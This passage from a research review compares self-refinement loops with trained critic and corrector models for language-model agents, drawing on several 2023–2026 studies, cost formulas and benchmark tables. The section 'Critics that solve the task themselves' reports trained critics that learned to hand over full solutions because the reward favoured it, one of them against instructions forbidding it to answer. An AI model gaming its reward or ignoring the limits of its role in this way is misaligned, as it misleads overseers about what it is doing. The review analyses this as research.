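The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because many of the first answers were surprisingly poor. Qwen2.5-7B's initial accuracy was 21.7% and Qwen2.5-72B's was 40.9%, but in *Confidence v.s. Critique* the same models began at 91.9% and 95.7%.

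The most likely reason is that many models had little opportunity to reason before answering. Some of Zhang's prompts asked directly for the final answer. In the OLMo-3-7B run, which Zhang describes in detail, the model could write at most 256 tokens and received its prompt without the usual chat formatting. Nine of the 18 models that began below 50% got worse after revision, compared with one of the ten that began above 50%. Most of the GSM8K losses therefore came from models performing far below their best, a condition that Kamoi and colleagues' criteria for a fair test rule out.

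Token limits may also have inflated some of the gains. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens before finishing its first attempt on 650 of the 1,319 problems. If other reasoning models had similar limits, revision may have helped them partly by giving them more tokens for reasoning. Some results reflect the surrounding program more than the model. OLMo-3-7B scored the same before and after revision because the program kept the first answer unless the model gave a clear instruction to change it, which the model never did.

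The BoolQ results are more informative, since most models began with accuracy between 80% and 90% and the questions need little written reasoning. They fit the general pattern that when a model is usually right and its answers are hard to check, asking it to review them tends to make them slightly worse overall.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict whether revision would help, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. Each classifier works like a very simple trained critic that decides whether to revise but offers no advice. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers selected by the classifier raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory,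 because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on questions outside its training data.

### Whether a fresh context is enough

If models overlook mistakes mainly because the mistakes are their own, a developer could hide where the answer came from and would not need to train a critic. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this idea by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. The measure is

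blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the fraction by which a model's accuracy falls when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If accuracy falls from 60% to 15%, the blind spot is 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

This figure overstates the problem for a refinement loop, which asks the model to review its own reply. In Tsui's test, the model only had the chance to continue after the error, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui had also planted the errors, so many of them were mistakes the model would not normally make.

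When real errors that models had made and failed to catch were moved into a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this range as a minimum for how many of its own errors a model has the knowledge to catch. The result suggests that a fresh context alone will leave most real mistakes uncorrected.

A model can also be made to reconsider without a separate context. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with reasoning mode off from 11.7% to 86.8%, about the same as the 84.3% the model reached with reasoning on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without this addition, probably because their training data contains many examples of a model correcting itself. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

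Another possible obstacle is that models resist changes to their own writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this on 85 drafts that had broken an instruction, for example by leaving out a required word. For each draft, the study offered one edit, which a program had confirmed would fix the problem, to the model that had written the draft and to a different model in a new conversation. Models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of the edits to another model's drafts. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

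The result suggests that the models, all mid-tier, were not especially resistant to edits of their own work. It doesn't show whether they could have found the problems themselves, because Guey and Bougault supplied the fix. All the edits offered were good, so a model that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. The second model also always came from a different family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from differences in how strict the models are.

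Evidence from code and document review is also uncertain. Song found that a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the score for a fresh session. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a follow-up, reports the original session's score as 24.6% and the fresh session's lead as significant. Either way, the lead is only a few points, and the follow-up found no benefit from additional rounds of fresh review. These tests also used planted errors, so they may overstate how well a fresh session finds the mistakes a model actually makes.

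In Anthropic's account of its separate evaluator agent, the engineer had to write criteria that turned subjective judgements into specific ones before the agent could grade designs reliably. Those criteria resemble the checklists in RefineBench, which greatly improved revision when models could see them. Some of the evaluator's advantage may therefore come from the criteria instead of the separate context.

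Tanveer's pilot on olympiad problems used real mistakes made by the generator. The generator noticed most of them, though it also raised many false alarms. It had more trouble fixing them, and repaired only 9 of the 41 errors it had flagged. It repaired 12 of the 27 errors flagged by the outside reviewer, who may have given better advice or flagged errors that were easier to fix. In either case, a critic that only made the generator more suspicious of its answers would not have helped much.

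A different model may still make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models, so as models improve, a reviewer that wasn't trained as a critic may share many of the generator's mistakes.

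## Direct comparisons of trained critics with the same model unaided

Supporters of a separate critic need to show that training helps it detect errors the generator misses. Tests of this are easy to get wrong because adding a trained critic usually changes several things at once.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test keeps four things equal:

- The generator. A loop that starts with better drafts will usually end with better answers, whatever the critic adds.
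- The critic's starting weights. If the trained critic began as a 4-billion-parameter model, its rival should be that same model with a critic's prompt. Otherwise the result may only show which model was stronger to begin with.
- Computation at inference. A critic brings extra model calls and extra room to reason, so the rival should get as much, perhaps as more attempts or longer reasoning.
- The training signal. If answer keys trained the critic, the same keys should also train a rival that has no separate critic, such as the generator alone or one model in both roles.

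If a trained critic beats a prompted copy of the same model, that shows training improved the critic, but not that a critic was the best use of the training data. Showing the latter requires a comparison with another trained system. CTRL compared its critic with the untrained model it started from, which tests only whether training helped. Critique-RL's comparisons with a directly trained generator and with SCoRe came closer to matching the training signal as well.

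Kamoi and colleagues also recommend scoring both the final answers and the critic's feedback itself, for instance by how often the critic detects errors. A generator can improve on a second try even when the critique is wrong.

### Self-Refine against Self-Correction

An early comparison of a prompted loop with a separately trained model fell short on all four points. Madaan and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems with Self-Refine and 45.9% with the corrector that Welleck and colleagues had trained, an apparent advantage of 9.8 percentage points for prompting.

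But the two loops started from different baselines. In Welleck and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 solved 36.8% of the problems before any correction. Madaan and colleagues list 52.0% for GPT-3 with a program-writing prompt alone, which is the most likely starting point for their loop. That score, without any refinement, is six points higher than the one Welleck and colleagues reached after correction.

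On those figures, the trained corrector added 9.1 points and Self-Refine added 3.7. These gains are about 14% and 8% of the answers that were wrong at first, so the trained corrector leads on both measures. The difference in shares is weak evidence, though, because the problems that a better prompt leaves unsolved are probably harder to fix.

The gap between the starting scores may come from the prompts or from the models. Welleck and colleagues' GPT-3 also answered by writing programs, but "GPT-3" was a family of models, and the two versions they tested solved 7.0% and 36.8% of GSM8K unaided.

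The answer key also complicates the comparison because it prevented the corrector from turning right answers into wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues' appendices do not make clear whether it did the same for Self-Refine. If it did, both gains are inflated; otherwise, Self-Refine achieved its smaller gain under harder conditions.

The resources also differed, since the small corrector revised each answer once, while Self-Refine could call GPT-3 for several rounds. The comparison shows little more than that a better first prompt helped more than this corrector did. To compare the two revision methods themselves, both would have to revise the same drafts.

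### How Caddie trains a critic

A much better controlled test appeared in October 2026. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, describe Caddie, a method for training a critic that advises an agent partway through a task. The agent here is a model that works in many steps, such as searching, reading the results and searching again. Its weights stay frozen while the critic learns:

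1. The agent starts a task, and the training program pauses it at a random step. For question answering, this is one of the first ten.
2. The critic reads everything that has happened so far and writes 16 alternative critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
3. The agent continues from the same point once for each critique, until the task ends.
4. A critique scores 1 if the agent then succeeds and 0 if it fails. A badly formatted critique scores −1.
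5. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of its group, as in CTRL, and updates only the critic.

In general the agent could continue N times from each critique, and the reward would be the average result:

reward = (number of continuations that succeed) ÷ N

A critique's advantage is about +3.9 if it is the only one of the 16 that leads to success, but only about +0.58 if it is one of 12 that do. A successful critique therefore has the largest effect on training when most of the others fail.

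With one continuation per critique (N = 1), a good critique can score 0 by chance. If a critique gives the agent a 50% chance of success, the standard deviation of the critique's reward is 0.5 with one continuation and about 0.22 with five. Polezhaev and colleagues used one because five gave similar final results.

Caddie doesn't need example critiques or separate training in judging answers, both of which CTRL and Critique-RL use in some form. Its critic never has to label a step right or wrong, which suits tasks where a search that finds nothing may still have been worthwhile.

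During a task, the agent decides when to ask the critic for advice, up to three times. It can't ask specific questions, because the critic only reads the history and comments on it. The agent is therefore still partly responsible for finding the mistake, although its prompt strongly encourages it to ask for advice at least once.

### Results against a prompted copy

The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts. A typical question might ask where the director of a certain film was born, so the agent must first identify the director. In one version the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. Polezhaev and colleagues used 200 questions with eight attempts at each, and separately tested 134 household tasks in ALFWorld.

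The agent was Qwen3-4B, and the critic started from the same weights. Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, served as a prompted critic for comparison.

| Critic for Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

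With supplied passages, using a prompted copy of the agent's own model as the critic added 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Training that copy added another 23.6 points. The agent, the critic's prompt and the limit on requests were the same, so this is strong evidence that training improved the advice. On ALFWorld, the prompted copy if anything slightly lowered the success rate, while the trained critic more than doubled it, although its training covered only three of the six kinds of household task.

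Training the critic mattered less with Wikipedia. The prompted copy achieved more than half the gain of the trained critic, and the trained critic's lead over prompted Kimi K3 was too small to count as a difference.

Polezhaev and colleagues then attached the same trained critic to three agents it had never advised. These are the results with supplied passages.

| Agent | No critic | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Kimi K3, prompted | Qwen3-4B, trained |
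|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

The last row is the most direct test of whether a strong model can do without a separate critic. Kimi K3 scored 38.6% unaided, 30.2% when prompted to act as its own critic, and 51.0% with a trained critic of only 4 billion parameters. The model could therefore use good feedback that it had failed to generate itself.

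I would not conclude that Kimi K3 is incapable of giving that advice.

The prompt may be partly responsible, since it has every critic advise what information to seek next but not judge whether the agent already has enough to answer. A capable critic that follows this instruction will tend to recommend more searching, which would help a small agent that gives up early and hurt a large one that searches too long. Consistent with this, prompted Kimi K3 was a better critic than prompted Qwen3-4B for the two weakest agents and a worse one for the two strongest. The trained critic had the same prompt but could learn from its rewards when to ignore the instruction. A fuller prompt might have narrowed the gap.

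The test also seems to understate what Kimi K3 can do, since alone it scored lower than Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. The agent could give at most 60 words of reasoning per step, its whole history had to fit in 8,192 tokens, and its answer had to match a reference answer almost exactly. Some of the trained critic's benefit may have come from habits that this test rewards, such as stopping in time and answering briefly.

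### Training the agent instead

Polezhaev and colleagues also used MuSiQue's answer key to directly train the agent, Qwen3-4B, with supplied passages. When it stopped improving, they froze it and trained a new critic to advise it.

| System | Supplied passages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent alone | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Untrained agent with its own trained critic | 46.9% | 21.1% |
| Trained agent alone | 49.7% | 19.7% |
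| Trained agent with a critic trained for the untrained agent | 51.7% | 24.4% |
| Trained agent with its own trained critic | 63.6% | 23.4% |

When passages were supplied, training the agent worked slightly better than training a critic for it, and the trained agent doesn't need a second model. Developers who can change the agent's weights therefore have a strong reason to train the agent first.

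The original critic raised the untrained agent's score by 25.3 points but the trained agent's by only 2.0. Much of its advice probably covered things the agent could learn on its own. The new critic added 13.9 points (standard error about 2.4) after the agent's own training had stopped helping. This is the study's best evidence for training a critic as well as a generator.

The 13.9-point gain is weaker evidence for separate weights. The agent and critic together had more training than the agent alone, because the critic's 2,000 steps came on top of the agent's 1,120. More of the same training would probably not have helped the agent, since it had levelled off. But the critic could also write up to 512 tokens per critique, while the agent had trained with a limit of 128 tokens per response. An agent that had learned to write a 512-token review of its own progress might have gained some of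 those points without a second model.

The results also do not show that critiques are the best use of the extra computation. Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish an advantage over models that only score attempts and select among them, which would require a comparison with matched compute budgets.

### Where the gains shrink

The trained critic was much less helpful to unfamiliar agents that searched Wikipedia. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 19.9% to 20.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 26.7% to 27.5%, but both gains were well within the margin of error. Only Kimi K3 improved substantially, from 20.1% to 26.3%. One possible reason is that the 20 supplied passages contain the evidence the agent needs, whereas a Wikipedia search may not return it even with good advice.

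Polezhaev and colleagues also tried the two MuSiQue critics on tasks the critics had not been trained for. DeepDive consists of hard questions that require web searches. The retail and airline tasks come from τ³, a customer service simulation in which the agent talks to customers and changes their orders or bookings.

| Agent and task | No critic | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Kimi K3, prompted | Trained on supplied passages | Trained on Wikipedia |
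|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DeepDive | 27.0% | 28.9% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 44.7% | 42.5% | 40.3% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 31.3% | 31.9% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepDive | 48.8% | 46.1% | 41.8% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, retail | 50.3% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.4% | 74.4% | 62.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

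Agents did better with the critic trained on Wikipedia searches than with no critic in all six cases. The critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on DeepDive by 4.3 points, perhaps because it had learned to rely on finding the evidence in the text it was given. Kimi K3, prompted to act as a critic, was the best critic for the larger agent on retail tasks but the worst of the five options on the other two sets of tasks.

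Several of these differences are tiny. The tests used only 64 DeepDive questions, 40 retail tasks and 20 airline tasks, so the larger agent's gain of 3.7 points on airline tasks amounts to less than one task. Repeating each task eight times reduces the noise from the agent's randomness but doesn't make 20 tasks representative of customer service.

Training a critic doesn't guarantee useful advice either. In the study, Agent-RRM, an evaluator trained on a teacher model's critiques and scores, cut Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on airline tasks from 74.4% to 49.4%. In one retail example, the customer had given up on changing a camera order and asked to cancel it, but Agent-RRM still commented on the earlier plan. The agent then transferred the customer to a human instead of cancelling the order. Agent-RRM was trained to evaluate attempts, while Caddie's critics learned from what an agent did after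 reading their advice.

The timing of a critique also affects scores. In extra runs on MuSiQue's supplied passages, Qwen3-4B received one critique at a fixed step and scored 17.8% when it came at step 3 and 30.9% at step 4. The model scored 21.6% with no critic in the main test, so a badly timed critique from a trained critic can apparently lower the score. Polezhaev and colleagues could explain only some of these effects. On airline tasks, for example, a critique at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, while one at step 3 might come too late.

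### Critics that solve the task themselves

Caddie works best on tasks that the critic can't finish alone. When Polezhaev and colleagues applied it to step-by-step maths, the critic began writing out solutions for the agent to copy after a few hundred training steps.

The reward encourages the critic to hand over solutions instead of giving advice. Suppose the critic can solve 80% of a set of problems, and its best general advice leads the agent to the right answer 60% of the time. If the agent copies whatever solution it receives, handing over solutions earns an average reward of 0.8, while giving advice earns 0.6. A correct solution earns the highest possible reward when the agent always copies it, so no advice can earn more.

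A critic can also supply the answer on tasks that require searching, though this is harder. The critic's instructions for MuSiQue forbid it to answer the question, but in a DeepDive example, the trained critic quoted a paper title in full and told the agent to return it. The agent had already found the title, so the critic probably helped by telling it to stop searching. A prompted Qwen3-4B critic, given the same evidence, recommended further checks, and the agent used up its budget without answering.

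This complicates the case for trained critics in general. CTRL and Critique-RL rewarded critics for successful revisions on self-contained programming and maths problems, so those critics also had an incentive to solve the problems themselves. If a critic improves results mainly by solving the problem, the experiment shows the value of a second trained solver but provides little evidence about whether weak criticism was the main limit on performance.

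The same doubt applies to correctors. Welleck and colleagues' small maths corrector fixed about 17% of GPT-Neo's wrong answers on GSM8K and about 19% of the original GPT-3's. We would expect similar rates if the corrector mostly solved each problem again, though they don't prove that it did. A corrector that relied heavily on the draft might have struggled with GPT-3's unfamiliar work.

### One shared model at equal training cost

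Polezhaev and colleagues did not train one model to both act and advise, so their results can't separate the benefit of learning to criticise from the benefit of having a second set of weights. ICRL doesn't settle the question either, because it did not compare its shared critic with a separate critic trained for the same generator. The comparison of Critique-RL with SCoRe also leaves it open, because SCoRe revises without writing a critique, so the two differ in method as well as in the number of models.

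A single model trained both to write and to judge answers would be a strong alternative to a separate critic, because practice at one task can help with the other. *Critique-Coder* reports that adding exercises in judging programs to a model's training also improved its logical reasoning. On four BBEH tasks, the model averaged 4.0 points more than one trained only to write programs. Training one model for both tasks could also hurt performance if they require conflicting changes to the weights.

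Researchers could run a direct test in Polezhaev and colleagues' set-up by training one copy of Qwen3-4B both to act and to advise, with as much computation as the separate agent and critic used together. The number and length of reviews would also have to match. If the single model reached 63.6% on MuSiQue, the gain would not depend on separate weights.

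## What each approach costs and how well it transfers

If one model trained to both generate and critique can match a generator with a separate critic, the choice between them depends on the resources each requires. Some approaches use most of their resources in training, while others use more for each answer. Changing the generator can also require developers to repeat the training.

### Counting the cost of a loop

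A first draft followed by k rounds of critique and revision takes 1 + 2k model calls, so four rounds take nine. A corrector that works without a critique takes 1 + k calls.

Counting calls understates the cost, because critics and correctors have more to read than the generator did. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, use a standard estimate of the arithmetic in one call:

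compute = 2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

If a question has 100 tokens, an answer 500 and a critique 200, a fresh answer takes 600 tokens (100 read, 500 written). One round of critique and revision takes 800 tokens for the critique (600 read, 200 written) and 1,300 for the revision (800 read, 500 written). The total is 2,100 tokens, as many as 3.5 fresh answers.

Keeping the history of drafts and critiques, as Self-Refine does, means later rounds use more tokens. In this example, the corrector reads 800 tokens in round one and 2,900 in round four. The nine calls together use as many tokens as 22 fresh answers, compared with 15 if the corrector sees only the latest draft and critique. The difference in price is usually smaller, because providers tend to charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and the loop outputs only as many tokens as 6.6 fresh answers.

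A small critic saves less compute than its size suggests, because the large generator still has to write the revision. If the critic is a tenth the size of the generator, the compute for a round falls from the equivalent of 3.5 fresh answers to 2.3.

| Approach | What developers train | Calls per answer | Generator's weights needed? | When the generator changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting one model | Nothing | 1 + 2k | No | Retest the prompts |
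| One model trained for both roles | The generator | 1 + k, or 1 + 2k with written critiques | Yes | Repeat the training |
| Separate critic | A second model, often small | 1 + 2k, of which k go to the critic | No | Retest the critic and perhaps retrain it |
| Separate corrector | A second model | 1 + k | No | Retest the corrector and perhaps retrain it |
| Outside information | Often nothing | 1 + k or 1 + 2k, plus the tool | No | Retest the prompts |

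Training data can be expensive. Supervised methods often need a great many examples of feedback, while reinforcement learning can work with far fewer tasks but needs many attempts at each. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of 200 tasks, 20 passes through the data and eight pieces of advice for each task on each pass, which adds up to 32,000 calls to the model receiving the advice. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. Their hardware was modest by comparison. Like Polezhaev and colleagues, they generally trained on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

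### Refining an answer or trying again

A system could spend the same compute on fresh attempts. Suppose a program can recognise a right answer, as it can when a task comes with tests. If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, and a round of critique and revision costs as much as m attempts, revising a wrong answer is the better choice when

recovery rate > 1 − (1 − p)^m

When m is 3.5, a revision round has to repair more than 54% of wrong answers if p is 20%, but only about 7% if p is 2%. Revision is therefore most likely to be worthwhile on problems that fresh attempts rarely solve, provided the drafts are close enough to correct to be repaired.

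Early tests of self-refinement did not closely match the number of model calls each method used. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues compared one Self-Refine answer with four unrevised answers from ChatGPT, and human judges preferred the refined answer to all four. But Self-Refine could use up to nine calls, while the unrevised answers took four. Much of the benefit came in the first round of refinement. Averaged over three models, the score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 after the next two. Later rounds helped more when the task was to include required words, where the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7.

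Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made a fairer comparison. Their models wrote programs, ran them against tests, and then explained and repaired the failures. The baseline wrote the same number of programs from scratch. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times the baseline with ten drafts and one repair of each, and 0.97 times the baseline with two drafts and ten repairs of each.

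GPT-4 was more likely to start near a correct program when it wrote several different drafts than when it repaired the same draft many times. Comparing the two by the number of programs written makes repair look slightly better than it is, because that count leaves out the tokens spent on explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same trends when they counted all the tokens written.

Repair worked better when the feedback was better. GPT-3.5 did better when it repaired programs using GPT-4's explanations than when it used its own or started again. When human programmers explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 explained the faults itself. These models are old, but the results show that the choice between repairing and resampling depends on how good the critic is, so a fixed rule is unlikely to hold.

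### Eight refined attempts against eight votes

Bilal and colleagues report a more favourable result for refinement on five sets of maths problems. Their system, which needs no training, writes eight solutions and takes each through four rounds. In every round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote then picks the final answer. This takes 8 + (8 × 4 × 3) = 104 calls to the model per problem.

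They compared it with a vote over eight unrevised solutions, and with a trained 32-billion-parameter scoring model that chose the best of eight. The accuracies below are averages over the five sets. The compute ratios are calculated from the reported differences, assuming eight sampled solutions take eight times as much compute as one.

| Model | Vote over eight | Trained scorer | Refinement and vote | Compute relative to voting | Compute relative to the scorer |
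|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 6 times | 3 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% | 34 times | 6 times |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 21 times | 12 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 23 times | 13 times |

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of starting solutions, not the compute. With the same compute, voting could have used roughly 50 to 270 solutions, depending on the model. They report the accuracy gained per extra 1,000 trillion operations, which is 17.1 points over voting for the smallest Qwen model and 1.4 for Llama. Llama's gain over the trained scorer is 0.5 points. This measure is positive whenever accuracy rises, so it cannot show that refinement was the best use of the extra compute.

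The results support only the narrower claim that refinement can get more out of eight starting solutions than a vote can, if the developer is willing to use the extra computation. Its advantage over the trained scorer is weak for Llama, which did better with refinement on two datasets, worse on two and the same on one.

More votes may not have closed the gap. Bilal and colleagues grouped Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions by similarity and found about 1.2 distinct groups among two solutions to an AIME 2024 problem, but only 2.5 among 32, so the extra solutions mostly repeated earlier approaches. Moshkov and colleagues similarly found that doubling the number of first attempts at olympiad proofs added little, while revision added a lot. On easier problems, however, Huang and colleagues found that voting beat debate when both used the same number of answers.

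The system could also use fewer calls. Bilal and colleagues removed the written critique, which cut the calls from 104 to 72. The smallest Qwen model still averaged 21.9%, keeping about 70% of its gain over voting. On the 40 problems of one contest set, Ministral scored 45.0% with two rounds (56 calls) and 42.5% with four. The difference is one problem, but it gives no reason to run the extra rounds.

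### Training with a cheap model and advising an expensive one

A trained critic is much more economical if it can serve models it never trained with, but the evidence that it can is mixed so far. Welleck and colleagues' maths corrector worked with a much larger generator when an answer key was used to stop it from changing right answers. Polezhaev and colleagues' critics helped unfamiliar agents more on some tasks than on others.

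In the most economical version of the idea, Asawa and colleagues trained small open models to advise a cheap commercial model, rewarding advice that led to a good result, and then gave the advisors' advice to a stronger model. On tax returns, the advisor is a critic because it reads a draft before commenting. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, it advises before the first draft. On software issues, it comments after every five steps the agent takes.

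| Task and measure | Cheap model, alone and advised | Stronger model, alone and advised |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, share correct | GPT-4.1 mini, 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2, 67.2% → 85.6% |
| Kalamang to English, similarity to the reference | GPT-4o mini, 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5, 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31.7 → 26.3 |

The tax result is the most striking. Training the advisor clearly mattered, since an untrained one lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%. But the test had only 25 returns, all from the easiest level, and GPT-5.2's gain amounts to between four and five of them. The software agents solved about as many issues as before in fewer steps, but all of those issues came from one Python library, and the advisor may have learned that library's layout.

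The translation gain shrank from 12.7 points to 1.6 because GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the advisor had gained from training. On MATH problems, an advisor didn't significantly improve even GPT-4o mini's performance. A small advisor seems to help most when training gives it something the larger model lacks.

Asawa and colleagues invented users who each wanted reviews of a particular length, but left those lengths out of the prompt. The advisor learned them from the scores alone. With 100 users, it raised GPT-4o mini's average reward from 0.62 to 0.85, while listing every user's preference in the prompt raised it only to 0.63. A simple program could look up the preferences once they were known, so the advisor's contribution was discovering them.

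When a 3-billion-parameter advisor helped a 7-billion-parameter model translate Kalamang, the score rose from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the larger model directly raised it to 42.4, so the advisor achieved about 70% of the gain. An advisor is therefore useful when the larger model's weights are inaccessible, but this result is not a good reason to avoid direct training when it is possible.

### A small critic for coding agents

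Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters to guide coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and gives a sentence or two of advice on each. Its instructions forbid it to write code or commands. The researchers trained the critics on critiques that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about agents' work on 500 tasks. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter critic further on pairs of critiques, one judged good and the other bad by a language model.

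On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the best trained critic for each of six frozen agents raised the agent's success rate by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Gandhi and colleagues reported the better of the two intervals for each setting, which slightly favours the critics. Training mattered, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained version raised it from 20.4% to 34.8%.

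Training the critic accounts for less of the improvement in GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent that gained the most. Working alone, the agent submitted a solution in only 36.0% of tasks and solved 21.6%. With an untrained critic, it submitted in 70.4% and solved 29.8%. With the best trained critic, it submitted in 83.4% and solved 37.6%. Some of the benefit probably came from getting the agent to finish, and the system also reminded agents to submit when they were running out of steps.

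The costs below cover both the agent and the critic. The last column is the cost per task divided by the success rate, and it is approximate because of rounding.

| Agent | Critic | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 8.8% | $0.05 | $0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained 8B | 13.8% | $0.04 | $0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 26.8% | $0.28 | $1.04 |
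| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 20.0% | $0.08 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Trained 8B | 25.2% | $0.03 | $0.12 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 38.2% | $0.17 | $0.45 |

The trained critic saved enough money to cover the cost of running it, because the agents needed fewer steps. If training a critic cost $2,000, for example, a saving of five cents a task would recover that cost after 40,000 tasks. Agents solved far more tasks with the large prompted critic, so it may be the better choice when a failed task is expensive. A developer willing to pay for Claude Opus 4.6 could also let it do the whole task, but the main experiments don't include that option.

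When Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the critic and could suggest exact commands and code, it raised Qwen3-32B's success rate to 40.6%. But in 23 of 50 tasks examined, more than 30% of the lines in the submitted solution came directly from the critic, so in those cases it was doing much of the agent's work. Training the 8-billion-parameter critic on such detailed critiques gave Qwen3-32B a success rate of 12.6%, slightly below the 13.8% from training it on general advice.

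The critics transferred well between agents. A critic trained only on another company's agent still raised the two Qwen agents' success rates by 3.6 and 2.6 points. Evidence for transfer to other code is weaker, because the training and test tasks were different but came from the same software projects. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, the 8-billion-parameter critic raised both Qwen agents' success rates by 2.0 points, or about six tasks each. Gandhi and colleagues also used agents that were weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger agent may make fewer of the mistakes this critic learned to catch.

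### Critics that go out of date

The same problem arises when a generator improves through training. A critic that has learned to catch missing steps becomes less useful once the generator stops leaving them out, and it may keep flagging them as missing. For example, Polezhaev and colleagues' original critic added little once they had trained the agent, but a new critic still helped.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, propose training the agent and critic together, in a method called ECHO:

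1. The agent attempts a task and receives a score.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The agent tries again once for each critique.
4. Training updates the agent towards the attempts that scored best, and the critic towards the critiques that led to the largest gains.

If s₀ is the score before the critique and s₁ the score after it, the critic's reward is

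reward = ln[(1.1 − s₀) ÷ (1.1 − s₁)]

The formula gives about 0.11 credit for an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 and about 0.41 for one from 0.8 to 0.9. It gives more credit at higher scores because the remaining mistakes are harder to find. Replacing it with the plain difference in scores lowered Qwen3-4B's result on WebShop from 90.0 to 86.7.

Li and colleagues also ran the method with a frozen critic. These are the results for Qwen3-4B. SciWorld simulates science experiments, and DeepSearch requires searching for answers.

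| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Critic trained alongside the agent | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

Freezing the critic lowered performance by an average of 8.3 points, and on two of the four tasks the agent did worse than with no critic. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the average drop was 6.0 points.

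These results show that training the critic helped, but not that a good critic had become outdated. Li and colleagues apparently froze the critic before it had learned anything, so its advice may have been poor throughout. Their comparison of failed attempts from early, middle and late training is better evidence of change, because the most common causes of failure shifted. On WebShop, the run with the frozen critic also looked strong early on but fell behind later.

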